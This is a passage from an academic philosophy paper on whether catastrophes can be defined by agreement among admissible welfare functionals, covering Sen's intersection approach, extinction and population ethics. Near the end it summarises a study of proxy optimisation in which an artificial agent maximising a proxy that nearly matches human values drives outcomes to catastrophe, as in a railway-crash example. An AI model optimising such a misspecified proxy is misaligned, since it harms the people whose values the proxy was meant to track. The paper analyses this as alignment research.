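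Sen accepts that listing valuable things is itself an exercise in valuation. The model in *Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) relies on evaluation just as plainly. It counts one thing as better than another if the first ranks higher in every permissible preference ordering, and calling a preference permissible is an evaluation.

#### Excluding as little as possible

We might exclude only functionals that almost nobody would defend, such as "10 minus pleasure", on which agony is good for the sufferer. Doing so would require an evaluative judgment, but not an arbitrary one.

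Bénicourt doubts that shared judgements extend very far. Sen hopes that people who disagree about taxes or inheritance can still agree to fight famine and genocide, but Bénicourt sees no guarantee of this if their views of justice differ. She is right about that, though the proposal could still work wherever people agree.

A minimal exclusion also admits some strange functionals. Sen observes that we can easily accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we cannot compare people's welfare exactly. Suppose Nero gained 10 points and 100,000 Romans lost 1 point each. Total welfare fell unless a point for Nero counts at least 10,000 times as much as a point for anyone else. Yet a functional that gives Nero this much weight need not treat anybody's agony as good. To exclude it, we have to limit how much more one being can count than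 another, and people may defend different limits.

#### Asking the people affected

Alexandrova recommends consulting people about how their well-being is measured, and we could let them choose the admissible functionals too. They may agree more than philosophers do. Sen cites a British study in which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used long questionnaires to ask people which goods they thought everyone needed, and the answers were fairly uniform. But animals and future people could not take part, and a catastrophe can change the answers of those who do, as the drug in Sedated would.

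Taking a set of weights from each person can also conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires us to prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, show that the intersection approach is incompatible with this principle unless everyone has the same preferences.

For example, Ann might value a unit of food at 2 and a book at 1, while Ben values food at 1 and a book at 2.

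| Distribution | Ann has | Ben has | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 food, 7 books | 0 food, 6 books | 9 | 12 |
| Second | 4 food, 1 book | 6 food, 3 books | 9 | 12 |

By anybody's weights, Ann has the better bundle in the first distribution and Ben has the better one in the second. If we want to help whoever is worse off, we should favour Ben in the first and Ann in the second, even though neither of them cares which distribution they get.

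#### Weights in place of a veto

If agreement must be unanimous, one perverse functional can destroy all of it. We could instead require, say, that an event be a catastrophe under at least two thirds of the functionals. Oppressed would still qualify after we added the perverse one, under 12 of 13. But the result would depend on how finely we divide the theories. If we replaced the use of capacities with separate measures of knowledge and friendship, each with the same scores as before, Sedated would be a catastrophe under 9 of 15 functionals instead of 6 of 12.

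Sen suggests weighting the goods themselves, using ranges rather than exact numbers. Suppose welfare gives weight q to the use of capacities and 1 − q to pleasure. Each being in Sedated then scores 9(1 − q) + q = 9 − 8q, compared with 6 in the status quo. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the two histories are unranked. If everyone accepts that q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the score is between 4.2 and 5.8, so Sedated is a loss but not a catastrophe. It is a catastrophe throughout the range only if every accepted value of q is at least 0.75. Narrower ranges settle more cases, but they require more specific judgements about what is good.

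Cato (2020), in *Extending the Intersection Approach*, agrees that the approach leaves too many pairs unranked, and examines ways to rank more of them. Under the simplest, one history is at least as good as another if any criterion ranks it so, which turns disagreements into ties. But these ties can be inconsistent with the rest of the ranking. Total pleasure ranks Sedated above the status quo, and the status quo above Halved. Total use of capacities ranks the status quo above Halved, and Halved above Sedated. Sedated therefore ties with both of the others, even though both criteria rank the status quo above Halved. No value functional could assign numbers that fit this pattern.

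### Extinction

Extinction is a severe test of the proposal because the conflicting views about it all have serious defenders. If the missing lives would have been good, people who add up welfare would count the earlier case of voluntary, childless extinction as an enormous loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so this extinction may be no loss at all. People who give overriding priority to preventing suffering may even think it an improvement. If all these views are admissible, voluntary extinction is not a catastrophe under the proposal.

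The views come closer to agreeing about violent extinction. A war that killed all eight billion or so people alive today would be terrible for each of them, so it would be a catastrophe on a person-affecting view too. The views would still differ enormously about how bad it would be. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a paper on the value of the distant future, quotes an estimate of 10¹⁴ lives to come, which is more than 12,000 for every person now living. Someone concerned only with suffering could still consider the war a gain if it prevented enough suffering later.

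#### How facts can narrow the disagreement

Tarsney and Thomas show that some of the disagreement about population depends on who else exists. Suppose the 100 beings in our example share their world with a million others, who have an average welfare of 1 and are unaffected by anything in the example. Average welfare is then about 1.0005 in the status quo, 1.00025 in Halved and 1 if none of the hundred ever lives. Halved now loses almost exactly half of what the hundred beings add to the average, whereas it lost nothing when we counted them alone.

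Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view, which gives a population the value

V = Σ (w − c),

where w is each being's welfare and c is a fixed level above which an extra life makes the world better. Here c is the average welfare of the unaffected population. They argue that the real unaffected population, which includes animals of the past, is much larger than the present human one.

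This can make people who use averages care about extinction, but only if human lives are better than the background average. If the million others had an average welfare of 7, each of the hundred beings would lower the average, and Halved would be an improvement. The results are also limited to theories that rank populations by how many beings have each level of welfare. They do not cover person-affecting views, which also consider who those beings are.

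#### Not knowing whether the future is good

Even people who add up welfare may disagree about extinction. *Axiological Cluelessness* argues that we may be unable to predict whether lives in the distant future will be good or bad on balance. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic forecasts, in which experts' accuracy fell towards chance within five years. The paper argues that if we have no evidence either way, good and bad futures are equally likely and the expected value of the distant future is zero. Extinction would then be bad mainly for the people it killed.

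It is doubtful that ignorance about how good future lives will be makes their expected value zero. Most beings try to avoid what hurts them, which is at least weak evidence that future lives will be good more often than bad. But someone who finds this evidence too weak to rely on could accept total utilitarianism without thinking extinction an enormous loss.

#### What would remain

Even if extinction didn't count as a catastrophe, histories in which many beings exist and fare very badly still would. Greaves expects that people who don't think extinction is very bad would still count some other events as existential catastrophes, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by new technology, but her extinction benchmark could no longer be used to define those events.

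Agreement about tyranny is less secure than Oppressed suggests, because the same hundred beings live in that history and in the status quo. A regime that lasted for centuries would affect who met whom, so most of its later subjects would never have existed without it. If their lives were poor but worth living, a person-affecting view might not count the regime as having harmed them. The clearest remaining catastrophes are therefore those that harm people who would exist anyway, or that create lives so full of agony that they are bad for those who live them.

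We could keep voluntary extinction in the category by declaring person-affecting and suffering-focused views inadmissible. But unlike excluding a functional that treats agony as good, this would take a side in an unresolved dispute.

### Simplicity, symmetry and stability

Perhaps we could choose a functional for its simplicity rather than for the values it assigns to histories. Simplicity is not evaluative in itself, although it depends on the language in which we describe the functionals. But one of the simplest functionals gives every history the same number, so under it nothing is ever a catastrophe. To exclude that functional, we would have to look for the simplest *plausible* one, and we judge plausibility partly by our views about what is good.

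A functional is symmetric between beings if swapping the welfare levels of any two of them never changes the value of the history. The total, the average and the welfare of the worst-off all pass this test, while a functional that counts only Nero's welfare fails. There is good reason to require symmetry, since a being's identity alone seems no reason to give its welfare more weight, but this reason is evaluative and a strict egoist would reject it. We also need to decide which differences between beings may count. Someone who thinks a point of welfare matters more in a person than in a shrimp will apply the test only to swaps within a species. Requiring symmetry is therefore not arbitrary, but it still depends on evaluative assumptions, and it leaves open whether to use the total or the average.

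Other conditions can narrow the set further. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study incomplete rankings for problems such as pandemics and global environmental policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They include the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off. This excludes functionals that favour inequality but leaves open how strongly to oppose inequality. Like symmetry, the principle is a widely accepted evaluative assumption.

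Stability under small changes looks more like a scientific standard. Halved loses exactly half of total welfare, so if one more being survived, it would no longer be a catastrophe by any of the 12 functionals. Oppressed would still be a catastrophe even if our measurements were somewhat wrong. All measurements contain errors, so we have a neutral reason to prefer verdicts that small errors would not change.

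However, stability alone cannot select a functional, because one that gives every history the same number is perfectly stable. Deciding which changes are small can also involve values. Suppose machines that behave like us but feel nothing gradually replace us. An outside observer might notice little change, but a hedonist would say that everything of value had gone.

### Familiar and extreme histories

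Functionals that agree about familiar histories may disagree about extreme ones. In ordinary life, people often enjoy using their capacities, so a measure of pleasure and a measure of capacities will rank many lives in the same order. The drug in Sedated makes the two measures diverge.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They write about artificial agents, but their theorems apply to any two functions, f and g, that score the possible states of a world. Here f represents what people value, and g is a proxy that has passed some test of similarity to f. An optimiser makes states with a high g more probable. Cross and colleagues call the proxy catastrophic if, for every optimiser and all starting probabilities, the expected value of f falls to its minimum as the optimiser's power grows without limit.

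One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. If both trains go straight, f is 0.9. If only one turns, f is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and if both turn, they crash and f is 0. The proxy g agrees with f on three of the four states but gives the crash a score of 1, so a powerful optimiser of g will cause the crash.

In a world with finitely many states, if f varies but no state has the top score of 1, a proxy can be catastrophic while disagreeing with f about only one state. Perfect states, those that score 1, provide some protection because, if f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must disagree with f about all of them and at least one other state. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, the proxy must disagree with f about at least 100 states, or 10 per cent.

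Cross and colleagues prove that, in their continuous model, no such test is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. One would exist even if we required f and g to differ by more than 0.001 in fewer than one in a million randomly sampled states. Roughly, g copies f almost everywhere but has a spike at the state where f is lowest, and the spike is so narrow that sampling almost never finds it.

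Two functions can also have different maxima when neither has a spike. Suppose f = 2a + b and g = a + 2b, where a and b are two goods that cannot add up to more than 10. Both functions increase with each good. But g is highest when a is 0 and b is 10, where f is only 10 out of a possible 20. In such cases, an optimiser of g always ends up at or near a point where one good can increase only if another decreases. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy can be highest at whichever of these points has the lowest f. People who agree about which goods matter but weight them differently may therefore still have very different views of the best history.

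These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to adopt one. Cross and colleagues describe the function with the spike as unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be safe. Agreement about familiar cases also remains a good guide to new cases that arise in much the same way, since f and g rarely differ in a random sample. It is a poor guide when someone looks for the history that scores highest by g, because the search can find a spike that sampling missed. We can therefore probably trust widely shared judgements about the next drought, but we have less reason to trust them about a government that uses every available means to raise measured happiness.

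Requiring unanimity is also a poor rule for deciding what to avoid. If f and g were both admissible in the railway example, the crash would not count as a catastrophe, because it is the best state by g. A more cautious rule, to avoid anything that is a catastrophe by at least one admissible functional, would rule out the crash, and also Halved and Sedated. But if the admissible set included the functional that scores beings at 10 minus their pleasure, this rule would forbid raising everyone's pleasure from 6 to 9, since that would reduce their scores from 4 to 1. Under either rule, we have to decide first which functionals are admissible.
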